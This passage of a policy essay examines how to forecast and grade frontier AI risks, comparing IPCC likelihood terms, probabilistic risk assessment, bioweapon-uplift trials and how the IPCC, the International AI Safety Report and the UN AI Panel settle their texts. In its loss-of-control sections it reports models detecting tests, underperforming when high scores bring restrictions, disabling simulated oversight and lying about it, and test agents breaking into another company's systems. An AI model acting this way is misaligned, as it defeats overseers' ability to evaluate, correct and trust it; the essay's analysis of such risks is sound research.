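| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
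| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

AI scored above the median forecast on four of the five tests, twice by a tiny margin. Five coin tosses give four or more heads 19% of the time, so this isn't evidence of bias. Some forecasts were too high. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast from 15 people was a FrontierMath score of about 66% at the end of 2025 (Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024)), but the actual score was 40.7%.

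The AI Digest forecasters mostly came from a group that expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also forecast only one year ahead, whereas the tournament participants forecast up to three. The evidence for underestimation is therefore strongest for panels of experts and superforecasters looking several years ahead, whose forecasts an assessment report is most likely to quote.

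### What can anyone score in AI risk?

Capability milestones are the easiest to check, but a high test score does not necessarily mean more harm. The AI Digest survey also included questions closer to risk, about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models.

| Risk area | Median probability of a higher level | Did OpenAI raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
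| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The Brier score for the first three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but most of the error came from the one on weapons, because they had not expected models to give non-experts meaningful help in creating such threats. The fourth question shows a weakness of forecasts about a company's own ratings, since the company can abolish the rating. Even if the rating remains, the answer reflects OpenAI's conclusion about the danger rather than observed harm.

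Incidents are closer to actual harm. The UN AI Panel points to AI incident databases maintained by the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and forecasters could predict how many incidents of a given kind these will record next year. But the counts depend on reporting as well as harm. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to report serious incidents, which could raise the counts even if AI became no more dangerous. A useful forecast would have to name the database, the type of incident and the minimum severity.

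Nobody can usefully score forecasts of an unprecedented catastrophe, because years without one are weak evidence and the catastrophe itself would be evidence that came too late to help. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe are only about 9% more probable if the second expert is right than if the first is. A catastrophe-free record would have to last about 250 years to be ten times more probable under the second expert's forecast.

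The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions in the 2022 tournament with the probabilities they gave to disasters by 2100, and found almost no correlation. Short-term accuracy has therefore given governments little reason so far to prefer either the more worried experts or the less worried ones.

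## Can likelihood terms be assigned to frontier AI risks?

Nobody can usefully score forecasts of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so assessors who call one "unlikely" may never learn whether they were well calibrated. They could use defined likelihood terms only for risks with a track record and keep calling the others "plausible", but governments would still have to make decisions about those others and would need some idea of the odds.

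### Why give odds at all?

When a government decides whether to pay for a safeguard, it assumes some probability of harm, even if nobody has stated one. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent a harm of £1 billion. If a ministry weighs only expected costs and rejects the safeguard, it is treating the harm as less than 1% likely. If the assessors wrote only "plausible", the figure has in effect come from an official who probably knows less about AI than they do.

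*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in laws and company policies. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets figures for catastrophic harm (more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but not for how probable the harm must be. Thresholds for extra safeguards often refer to "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon, without specifying how much help is meaningful.

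Vague words can also make experts seem to disagree more, or less, than they do. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could hold both views, even though they sound opposed.

A shared scale would also let readers compare reports over time. If assessors called an outcome "very unlikely by 2030" in one edition and "unlikely by 2030" in the next, readers would see that the assessment had changed and could ask why.

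One AI safety researcher has proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, arguing that most people who disagree about AI risk, especially outside the field, are honestly confused about what researchers are claiming. Climate scientists have spent some thirty years refining their terms on an equally controversial subject, and readers benefit when different fields use the same words. A commenter suggested printing the number after each term, which the experiments on readers also support. The main difficulty, according to the proposal, is that AI researchers sometimes need to express odds far below 1% or far above 99%.

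### Estimating accidents that have not happened

Nobody can check predictions of AI catastrophes against past records, as flood modellers can with floods. Jackson and colleagues note that waiting for the necessary data would defeat the purpose of the models. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says informed people still can't agree on how worried to be because there has been no real AI-enabled biological attack.

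Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure by breaking it down into smaller failures, giving each a probability and combining the results. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, have turned it into a procedure for AI:

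1. Assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the world and the parts of society it could affect.
2. For each item, they write scenarios in which one event leads to another and finally to harm.
3. They estimate the probability of each step and choose a likelihood level and a severity level for the outcome.
4. They record their evidence and assumptions, compare their estimates with those of other assessors and discuss large differences.

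The analogy with reactors is limited because engineers can measure how often pumps and valves fail, but a neural network has no comparable parts. Wisakanto and colleagues liken assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. They therefore ask for estimates in bands that each cover a factor of ten, instead of exact figures.

The results may still be biased both upward and downward, and nobody knows which bias is larger. When assessors disagree after discussion, the procedure keeps the highest well-justified estimate to avoid understating the risk. This is reasonable for a safety check, but it produces a cautious upper estimate, not a calibrated probability. However, assessors can only include scenarios they have thought of, and participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop warned that many AI risk models may therefore give only a lower bound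 on the total risk.

The IPCC rules set out by Mastrandrea and colleagues allow a likelihood to be based on experts' judgement without a historical record, but confidence in that likelihood should be high. For most estimates of catastrophic AI risk, confidence would be too low.

### When nobody understands the mechanism

Authors who can't justify a likelihood can still give a confidence level or, failing that, rate the evidence and agreement. So if researchers don't understand how an AI risk would arise, that is a good reason to omit a probability but not these other ratings.

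Assessors can also grade a cause and its effect separately. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest this for severe outcomes that are nearly certain once the cause has occurred, even if the cause is very uncertain. For example, assessors may have little idea whether a company will publish the weights (the learned parameters) of a dangerous model, but still have very high confidence that the company couldn't recall them once published. A government can act on that finding without knowing how likely publication is.

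### Attackers who adapt and warnings that work

Unlike the climate, criminals and hostile states change their behaviour to get round defences. Jackson and colleagues point out that most AI risk models describe one likely attack on one assumed set of defences, although both sides change their methods from month to month. If assessors rate one method of attack "very unlikely" because the defences are good, attackers may switch to another, which would leave the rating correct but of little use.

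Defining the event by its outcome, such as a hospital shutdown lasting more than a week, helps because the definition then covers every method of causing it. Forecasting can be possible even when human adversaries are involved. The Canadian intelligence analysts were well calibrated on the decisions of foreign governments, which also adapt, although a typical forecast covered only about six months.

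The problem is worse if the adversary is the AI system under assessment. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Evidence from such tests may be misleading, so a forecaster who relies on it should lower the confidence level.

Warnings can also change what happens. Suppose assessors think there is an 80% chance that governments will require safeguards, and that an attack has a 5% chance if they do and a 40% chance if they don't. The overall probability is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. A minister who reads only "12%" may decide that the safeguards are unnecessary, which would raise the chance to 40%. The assessors should therefore publish the two conditional forecasts. These are also easier to judge afterwards, because an attack that safeguards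 prevented would not count against the 40% forecast.

### Chains of likely steps

Most scenarios for an AI catastrophe require several things to happen. Suppose there are four independent steps and assessors call each one "likely", which on the IPCC's scale means 66–100%. The chance of all four happening is then between 19% (0.66⁴) and 100%, so the whole scenario could be anything from "unlikely" to "virtually certain". EFSA's narrower definition of "likely", 66–90%, reduces the range to 19–66%, which is still too wide for most decisions.

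Even the 19% minimum assumes that the steps are independent. Four events with a 66% chance each might never all happen together, for example if two of them happening together always prevents a third.

More often, success at one step makes success at the others more likely, and multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent makes the scenario look too improbable. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that unskilled people would almost certainly fail because so many steps must succeed. If the steps are independent, seven steps with a 50% chance each have a combined chance of less than 1%. But suppose half the people attempting a seven-step project are skilled and complete each step 95% of the time, while the rest complete each step 5% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 35% of attempts succeed.

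Jackson and colleagues expect this sort of link in AI risks, because an AI model that is good at one part of an attack tends to be good at the others. They say that most current risk models nevertheless assume independence.

Likelihood also depends on the number of attempts. If a hundred groups each make one independent attempt with a 0.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. Assessors need to say whether a likelihood refers to one attempt or to all attempts in a country over a year.

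Wisakanto and colleagues avoid the independence problem by estimating the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. They multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. With probabilities of 90%, 20% and 5%, the result is 0.9%. Assessors should publish that result as well as the three inputs, since readers can't calculate it from the terms "very likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely".

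### One in a hundred or one in a million?

The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%), can be too broad to show whether a safeguard against catastrophe is worth its cost. Suppose a screening programme costs £20 million a year and would halve the annual chance of an attack that would cause £100 billion of damage. The expected savings exceed the cost only if the chance without the programme is above 0.04%, and "exceptionally unlikely" covers probabilities both above and below that.

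| Chance of an attack each year | Expected damage prevented each year | More than the £20 million cost? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £500 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | £50 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | £5 million | No |
| 1 in 100,000 | £500,000 | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £50,000 | No |

The programme breaks even at a chance of 1 in 2,500. An IPCC author would have to use the same term for every row.

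Wisakanto and colleagues define their likelihood levels on a logarithmic scale, where each level covers a fixed multiple instead of a fixed number of percentage points. The highest runs from 1 in 1 to 1 in 10, the next from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, and so on down to 1 in 100 million. On these figures, the government would know that the programme was worth paying for if assessors put the probability of the attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and that it was not if they put it below 1 in 10,000.

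The scale's top level covers everything from 10% to 100%, so it can't distinguish an improbable event from a near certainty. The scale also has a gap, because its lowest level begins only at one in a trillion. Aviation regulators require the chance of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour, and a probability that small could fall in the gap.

Small probabilities are also hard to judge by feel. Wisakanto and colleagues use throwing a double six three times in a row as a reference example for probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The actual probability is 1 in 46,656, which is two levels lower on their scale. If a dice throw is this easy to misplace, assessors could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic.

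Combining likelihood and severity into one score can hide large differences in likelihood. In Wisakanto and colleagues' table of risk levels, which runs from 0 to 9, a global catastrophe with a 1 in 200 chance scores 8, and one with a 1 in 2 million chance scores 6. A government choosing between safeguards would need the likelihood band as well as the score.

A practical compromise is to keep the IPCC's words for probabilities above 1% and add numerical bands below, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". The extra bands wouldn't need names, since readers already struggle with more than about seven terms. Assessors who can't choose one band could give a range that spans several, such as "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100". That range is very imprecise, but a government could learn from it that the answer depends on evidence nobody has yet, which it couldn't learn from "exceptionally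 unlikely".

### What "could not rule out" means

The AI companies that added safeguards in 2025 could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons. This means only that the companies' evidence was compatible with the models providing that help, and it was also compatible with their providing none. The phrase "could not rule out" describes the limits of the evidence, so it fits any probability above zero, and a company that had done no tests could truthfully use it.

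Tests of AI models are also much better at showing that a danger exists than that it doesn't. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that a test can prove that a model has a capability, but a model that fails the test may still have it if the testers did not find the right way to bring it out.

To turn an inconclusive test into a probability, an assessor needs two more pieces of information. One is how probable the danger seemed beforehand. The other is how often the test would be inconclusive for a dangerous model and for a harmless one. Suppose the danger seemed 20% likely, and the test is inconclusive for 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. The probability of danger after an inconclusive test is

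0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%.

If the test is inconclusive equally often for both kinds of model, the figure stays at 20%. "Could not rule out" is the right description in either case.

The phrase also covers different decisions. According to Bengio and colleagues, Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached its danger threshold, but could not rule out that further tests would show it had. OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning that the company had defined in advance. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says that the companies could "no longer" rule out such help. The added words suggest that they once could, which is a stronger claim about how the danger has changed.

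Companies could be more informative by saying what they can rule out. For example, they could write that a model probably raises a novice's chance of success at a given task by no more than a factor of three. At least one research team has published a result of this kind.

### Grading three AI risks

The IPCC rates evidence and agreement before it assigns confidence and likelihood. This method can be tried on a well-documented harm, a disputed one and a speculative one. Each harm first has to be divided into specific findings, because the evidence is often much better for one part than for another. Another team might choose somewhat different grades.

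| Finding | Evidence | Agreement | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use AI-generated voices and videos for fraud | Robust | High | Statement of fact |
| AI has increased total losses from fraud | Limited | Medium | Evidence and agreement only |
| AI helps novices with biology tasks on a computer | Medium | High | High confidence |
| AI from mid-2025 did not greatly improve novices' success in a laboratory | Medium | Medium | Medium confidence |
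| AI has made a biological attack by novices more probable | Limited | Low | Evidence and agreement only |
| Leading AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested | Robust | High | Very high confidence |
| Humans will lose control of an AI system by 2040 | Limited | Low | Evidence and agreement only |

#### Fraud

Bengio and colleagues describe documented cases in which executives transferred millions to fraudsters who used AI to impersonate someone. In one study they cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. No serious expert disputes that such fraud happens, so a likelihood term would only make it sound doubtful. The IPCC allows authors to state a finding as fact when the evidence for it is overwhelming.

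The total damage is much less clear. Most evidence comes from incident databases and the press, and victims are often too embarrassed to report fraud. Reported incidents involving AI-generated content have risen sharply since 2021, but some of the rise may come from greater attention. Criminals may also be using AI for frauds they would have committed anyway. Most experts would probably expect some increase in losses, but there is little evidence for estimating its size. A single high grade for "AI-enabled fraud" might lead officials to think that its cost was well established too.

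#### Help for novices seeking biological weapons

Results depend on whether researchers test people at a computer or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet. AI made no clear difference on one benchmark, which required long written answers. Hindustan Times reports that novices using AI scored 28% on a virology test on which leading experts averaged 22%.

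The largest laboratory trial had a much weaker result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

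The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. After the trial, the researchers therefore pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a doubling, but a tripling is improbable. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

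The same analysis gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task, which would be "likely" on the IPCC's scale. But an assessment team shouldn't adopt the figure as it stands, because it comes from one trial and from a statistical model the researchers chose after seeing the data. The figure also doesn't measure whether the help is large enough to matter. The trial supports both "AI probably helps novices" and "AI did not greatly help novices", and a report that quoted only one would mislead its readers.

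Agreement on the laboratory finding is medium because results from other studies are mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which AI without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a weapon, although earlier studies found little or no effect. An analysis of the laboratory trial's conversations by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, found that the AI models often gave wrong advice. Better models might therefore help more, so the finding should always include the date of the models.

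None of these results is close to an estimate of the probability of an attack. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters and gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, which most would-be attackers don't have. Their trial also did not test whether anyone would want to carry out an attack.

Experts who seem to disagree may be talking about different groups of AI users. The head of MI5, Ken McCallum, has warned that AI could make biological weapons easier for terrorists to obtain, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian. The same article quotes Filippa Lentzos of King's College London as saying that AI amplifies expertise but doesn't replace it, though she was discussing organisations that already have skilled researchers. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy considers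 the effect of today's chatbots on overall biological risk fairly limited, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek article about that newspaper's reporting. A report should rate the risks from novices and trained scientists separately before it concludes that experts disagree.

For an attack by novices, the limited evidence and low agreement rule out a confidence level under the IPCC's rules.

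#### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. Assessors can grade some of the evidence for each condition even if they can't grade the outcome.

The evidence that models can recognise tests is good, because developers and outside evaluators have both observed it repeatedly. In laboratory experiments where researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. This shows that models can behave this way, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so without such an instruction.

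In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Later that year, the UN AI Panel issued its brief on the agents that broke into another company's systems during OpenAI's tests. The break-in doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, but it is a good reason to reassess the February finding. Any grade given to that finding would have needed a date next to it.

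On loss of control by 2040, experts disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues also note a lack of detailed threat models and uncertainty estimates. The IPCC's rules therefore allow neither a confidence level nor a likelihood. "About as likely as not" would be wrong, because it means a probability of 33–66%, which nobody can support.

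A blank in the likelihood column could be just as misleading if officials take it to mean that the risk is negligible. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to describe improbable outcomes with very large or irreversible effects, in words if they have no figures. For loss of control, the authors could explain why they give no likelihood, say how bad the outcome could be, and list the observations that would change their assessment. One would be seeing an AI system copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its developer tried to shut it down.

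## Who decides what a consensus report says?

Two teams of assessors can follow the IPCC's instructions, look at the same evidence on loss of control and still choose different grades. So the report a government reads depends partly on who drafts it, who can object to it and who makes the final decision. The IPCC requires governments and scientists to agree on every line of its summaries. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves the final decision to its chair. The UN AI Panel's members endorse their report collectively, but they had not published a rule for settling disagreements when the first report came out.

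### How the IPCC approves a summary

An IPCC report takes years and goes through these steps:

1. Governments approve an outline of the report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, its elected leadership, chooses authors from among them, looking for a mix of regions, disciplines and institutions as well as expertise.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts review it. The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval, and Publication* normally give them eight weeks, and never less than six.
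4. The authors revise the draft, and experts and governments both comment on the new version.
5. Governments comment separately on the draft summary for policymakers.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.
7. Governments accept the full report.

Review editors make sure that authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025). When the report comes out, the IPCC also publishes the earlier drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' answers. Readers can then look up whether a reviewer objected to calling a finding "likely" rather than "very likely", and what the authors replied.

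Acceptance is different from approval. The IPCC (2018) defines acceptance to mean that governments have not discussed the material line by line, but that it still gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view. At that stage, governments can record substantial disagreements but can no longer change the report. They can negotiate only the summary, which is the part ministers are most likely to read.

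But governments have influence long before the final meeting. *Politics of approval*, a study of these sessions, traces their efforts to shape the text from the election of the Bureau through the outline, the choice of authors and the reviews. Delegates often get the final draft of the summary only a day, or even an hour, before the session opens.

Approval requires consensus, so a single delegation can hold up a sentence. If each of the 195 member governments independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁵, or about 86%. The scientists can also veto any change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*).

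### What governments cut in Berlin

A veto protects authors better against false additions than against deletions. In April 2014 delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of Working Group III's report on limiting climate change. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, later published a letter of complaint to the group's co-chairs. He wrote that delegates would approve the passage on cooperation only if everything that made any government uncomfortable was removed, which was almost three-quarters of the text. Sometimes one or two countries were enough to get a sentence removed. Governments also removed graphs of emissions by countries' income group.

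The authors had little to veto, because removing a true sentence doesn't make the remaining ones false. The longer documents behind the summary kept the graphs and the discussion of cooperation, but an official who read only the summary would not have known what was missing.

Defenders of line-by-line approval say it commits governments to the findings. Bommasani describes an understanding that governments should not reopen an approved summary in UN climate negotiations. This understanding gives the summary what other researchers have called a "perceived binding force". *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025), a United Nations University policy brief, also credits the procedure with securing political support, but adds that it is slow and brings negotiation into a scientific text.

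This advantage covers only the sentences that stay in the report. No government was bound by the sentences it had removed in Berlin. If the IPCC's procedure were used for AI, the United States and China might both approve a finding about loss of control that they would later find hard to disown. They might also agree to delete every sentence that reflected badly on their own companies.

### A chair with the final decision

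The *International AI Safety Report* does not need government approval. The rules for its first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give Bengio, as chair, the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Countries nominate advisers, who meet at least twice during the writing.

Suppose the writers call a dramatic acceleration in AI progress "plausible", and one of these advisers thinks it is "unlikely". The adviser can say so at a meeting, and the chair and the secretariat then try to get the advisers to agree. If that fails, the chair decides. The adviser later sees a near-final version and, if they still disagree, can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. An IPCC delegate with the same objection could have kept the sentence out of the summary.

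Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process for the 2026 edition. Specialists review early drafts, then the country nominees, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft. The nominees give "technical feedback only", and the writers use comments where they think it appropriate. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers. These companies know their own models better than anyone else, but they have an interest in how the report describes them. The 2024 rules don't require the writers to publish the comments or their answers, so an outsider has no easy way to check whether a company persuaded the writers to soften a sentence.

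The arrangement depends heavily on the UK government and on Bengio. The government commissioned the report and has agreed to provide its secretariat until the report has a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). Part of the secretariat for the 2026 edition came from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded.

The report's independence from other governments also means that those governments have promised nothing. The country nominees are supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, but their governments have not approved any of the text. The 32 countries and organisations that Bengio and colleagues list as nominating advisers for 2026 include China but not the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. The US absence did not stop publication, whereas a US objection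 could have stopped an IPCC summary. But it also leaves the US government with no stake in the result.

### Forty members and a "broad consensus"

An open call for members of the UN AI Panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with no more than two from any one country. The United Nations' *FAQ* about the Panel says that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Each member has pledged not to take instructions from any government.

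The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI met in person for three days and online more than 60 times to write the *Preliminary Report*. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The Panel says the report lays the foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so the report apparently did not go through the kind of outside review that takes the IPCC months.

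The Panel's members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Readers can't tell from this how much support any particular finding has. Suppose the report contains 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejects five. Every member can honestly claim broad agreement. The 200 rejections might be spread evenly, so that 38 members support each finding, or they might all fall on the same ten findings, so that half the Panel rejects each of those. A government would want to know if half the Panel rejected a finding about loss of control.

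This design came out of a dispute between governments. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, recounts the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the Panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts, while countries of the Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance, but four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for big American ones.

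Governments could not agree on detailed working principles either, so they left the Panel's leadership, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, to write the rules. The IPCC started similarly. Its first chairman, Bert Bolin, recalled that it at first followed the World Meteorological Organization's procedures when in doubt (cited in Târziu, 2024, *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?*). It had its own rules by March 1991, but not until after its first report had come out. Governments have kept revising them, and the IPCC (2013) lists seven sessions at which they amended the 1999 version. The lack of rules in July 2026 is therefore less alarming than it would be when the Panel produces its first full report.

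| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Bureau, from nominations | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who settles the wording | Governments and authors for the summary, authors for the full report | The chair, with an independent writing team | The members, by a method not stated in the first report |
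| What a dissenter can do | Block a line of the summary, or record a disagreement with the full report | Ask for a footnote or a note in an appendix | Decline to endorse a point, without readers learning which |
| What governments have agreed to | Every line of the summary | Nothing in the text | Nothing in the text |
| Time | Six to seven years for a cycle | About a year between full editions | About three months for the first report |

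The two AI reports save time mostly by leaving out government approval, and the Panel also saved time on outside review. Bengio leads both reports, and at least two other members of the Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Because of this overlap, if both reports call a risk serious, that is weaker confirmation than if two separate groups of experts did.

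### The criticism of July 2026

A week after the *Preliminary Report* came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not shown that it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They say they have no evidence of capture by companies or donors, but they object that readers have to take the Panel's independence on trust. Virginia Dignum was not opposed to the idea of such a panel, since she had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating one.

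The Panel's mandate is to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists, but Tucker and colleagues think it smoothed over the disagreement. They quote its disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point". The actual wording is that no member is *expected* to endorse every point, which is milder and would be true even if all 40 agreed with everything. The Panel does report some disputes, for example among economists who forecast productivity, but it never says where its own members differ. Tucker and colleagues are also right that it gives no threshold for consensus, so a reader can't tell whether a finding needed the support of 21 members or 39.

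The United Nations says Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest. Tucker and colleagues object that nobody has published these declarations member by member. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the IPCC keeps its own confidential and has a standing committee review them. The case for publishing declarations is stronger in AI, where companies employ many of the leading experts and some of the Panel's own members. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee, with rules on when members must step aside.

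The Panel names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, notes below the article that it has also received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments filter the Panel's reports, as they do the IPCC's summaries. The United Nations had largely answered this in an earlier *FAQ*, and the Panel states that it had full discretion over the content. It is less clear who sets the agenda. The Panel says that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Tucker and colleagues suspect that some of the Panel's most prominent members also influenced the agenda, because the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches their research interests. Without an account of how the Panel ranked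 its topics, nobody can tell whether those members persuaded the others or just had more say.

They also object to some of the evidence. The Panel warns that developers do many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies on results from developers, or groups close to them, for many of its claims about what AI can do. It doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies:

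- a published method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and deciding when members disagree
- summaries of meetings, records of deliberations and answers to expert feedback
- competing scientific positions set out side by side, with calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is for each
- published declarations of interest and details of funding, with a committee to manage conflicts
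- pooled funding, and a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which the UN's technology office coordinates

The first and third would help readers most and need no permission from governments. The Panel could start by reporting how many members supported each major finding. Whether to publish full records of deliberations is a harder choice, because a member whose government dislikes a finding may speak less freely if the minutes are public. Publishing comments on drafts and the authors' answers, as the IPCC does, would give outsiders much of the same information with less of that risk.

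### Other ways to settle the text

Before governments agreed on the Panel, Oxford researchers Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested giving governments a limited say in its reports. Under their plan, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, 15 to 20 experts would write the annual report and a council of 40 elected member states would approve it. The experts' text would stand unless the council voted by a two-thirds majority to change it, but any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus, but could do so by a two-thirds majority if it couldn't reach consensus.

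With 40 members, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. A government that disliked a paragraph, as some did in Berlin, would need 26 allies to remove it. Otherwise, it could only record its objection publicly. That is a clear improvement on a rule that lets one or two countries delete a sentence. But 27 governments could also rewrite a finding over the experts' objections, because Morse and colleagues intend the two-thirds vote to "overrule" the expert committee. IPCC authors can veto such changes. Giving the experts in the Oxford scheme the same veto would remove its worst risk while still preventing one or two countries from deleting a sentence.

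Morse and colleagues also propose that the experts include all credible positions, so that they would only have to agree on which positions are credible. Companies and civil society groups would each have an advisory council, which could add a footnote if its members were unanimous.

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who has also written for the *International AI Safety Report*, thinks that scientists should build consensus before anybody tries to report it. In his view that report is the best available synthesis of evidence, but a synthesis can only pass on whatever agreement already exists. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to do the earlier work. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests three trials:

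- a standing group that works on consensus all year and presents its conclusions at the conference
- a special track, for one year, for papers that survey scientists' views or explain why studies conflict
- a debate on a disputed question, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference

He would begin with technical questions that policymakers already face, such as which tests of AI models are reliable enough to use in regulation and whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them. A US executive order did this with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

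The surveys are the most useful part of the plan, because they would replace "broad consensus" with a figure. If 80% of researchers trusted a test before the debate and 50% afterwards, a government would learn that the earlier agreement had been shallow. But conference attendees are a poor sample for many questions in the two AI assessments. AI researchers have no special authority on labour markets or pandemics, and Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money. He believes the conference could manage this through conflict-of-interest rules like those it already uses for reviewing papers.

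Velasco and colleagues take their lessons from older bodies. (Lucia Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the Panel's secretariat, so the brief is not an outside view.) They argue that the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation has kept its authority since 1955 because it assesses the evidence and leaves safety standards to others. The committee has a stable income from the UN's regular budget but can be slow to respond to new issues. A joint group of UN agencies on marine pollution can quickly bring together 15 to 20 experts on a new threat, but its advice has to pass through several agencies before governments act on it.

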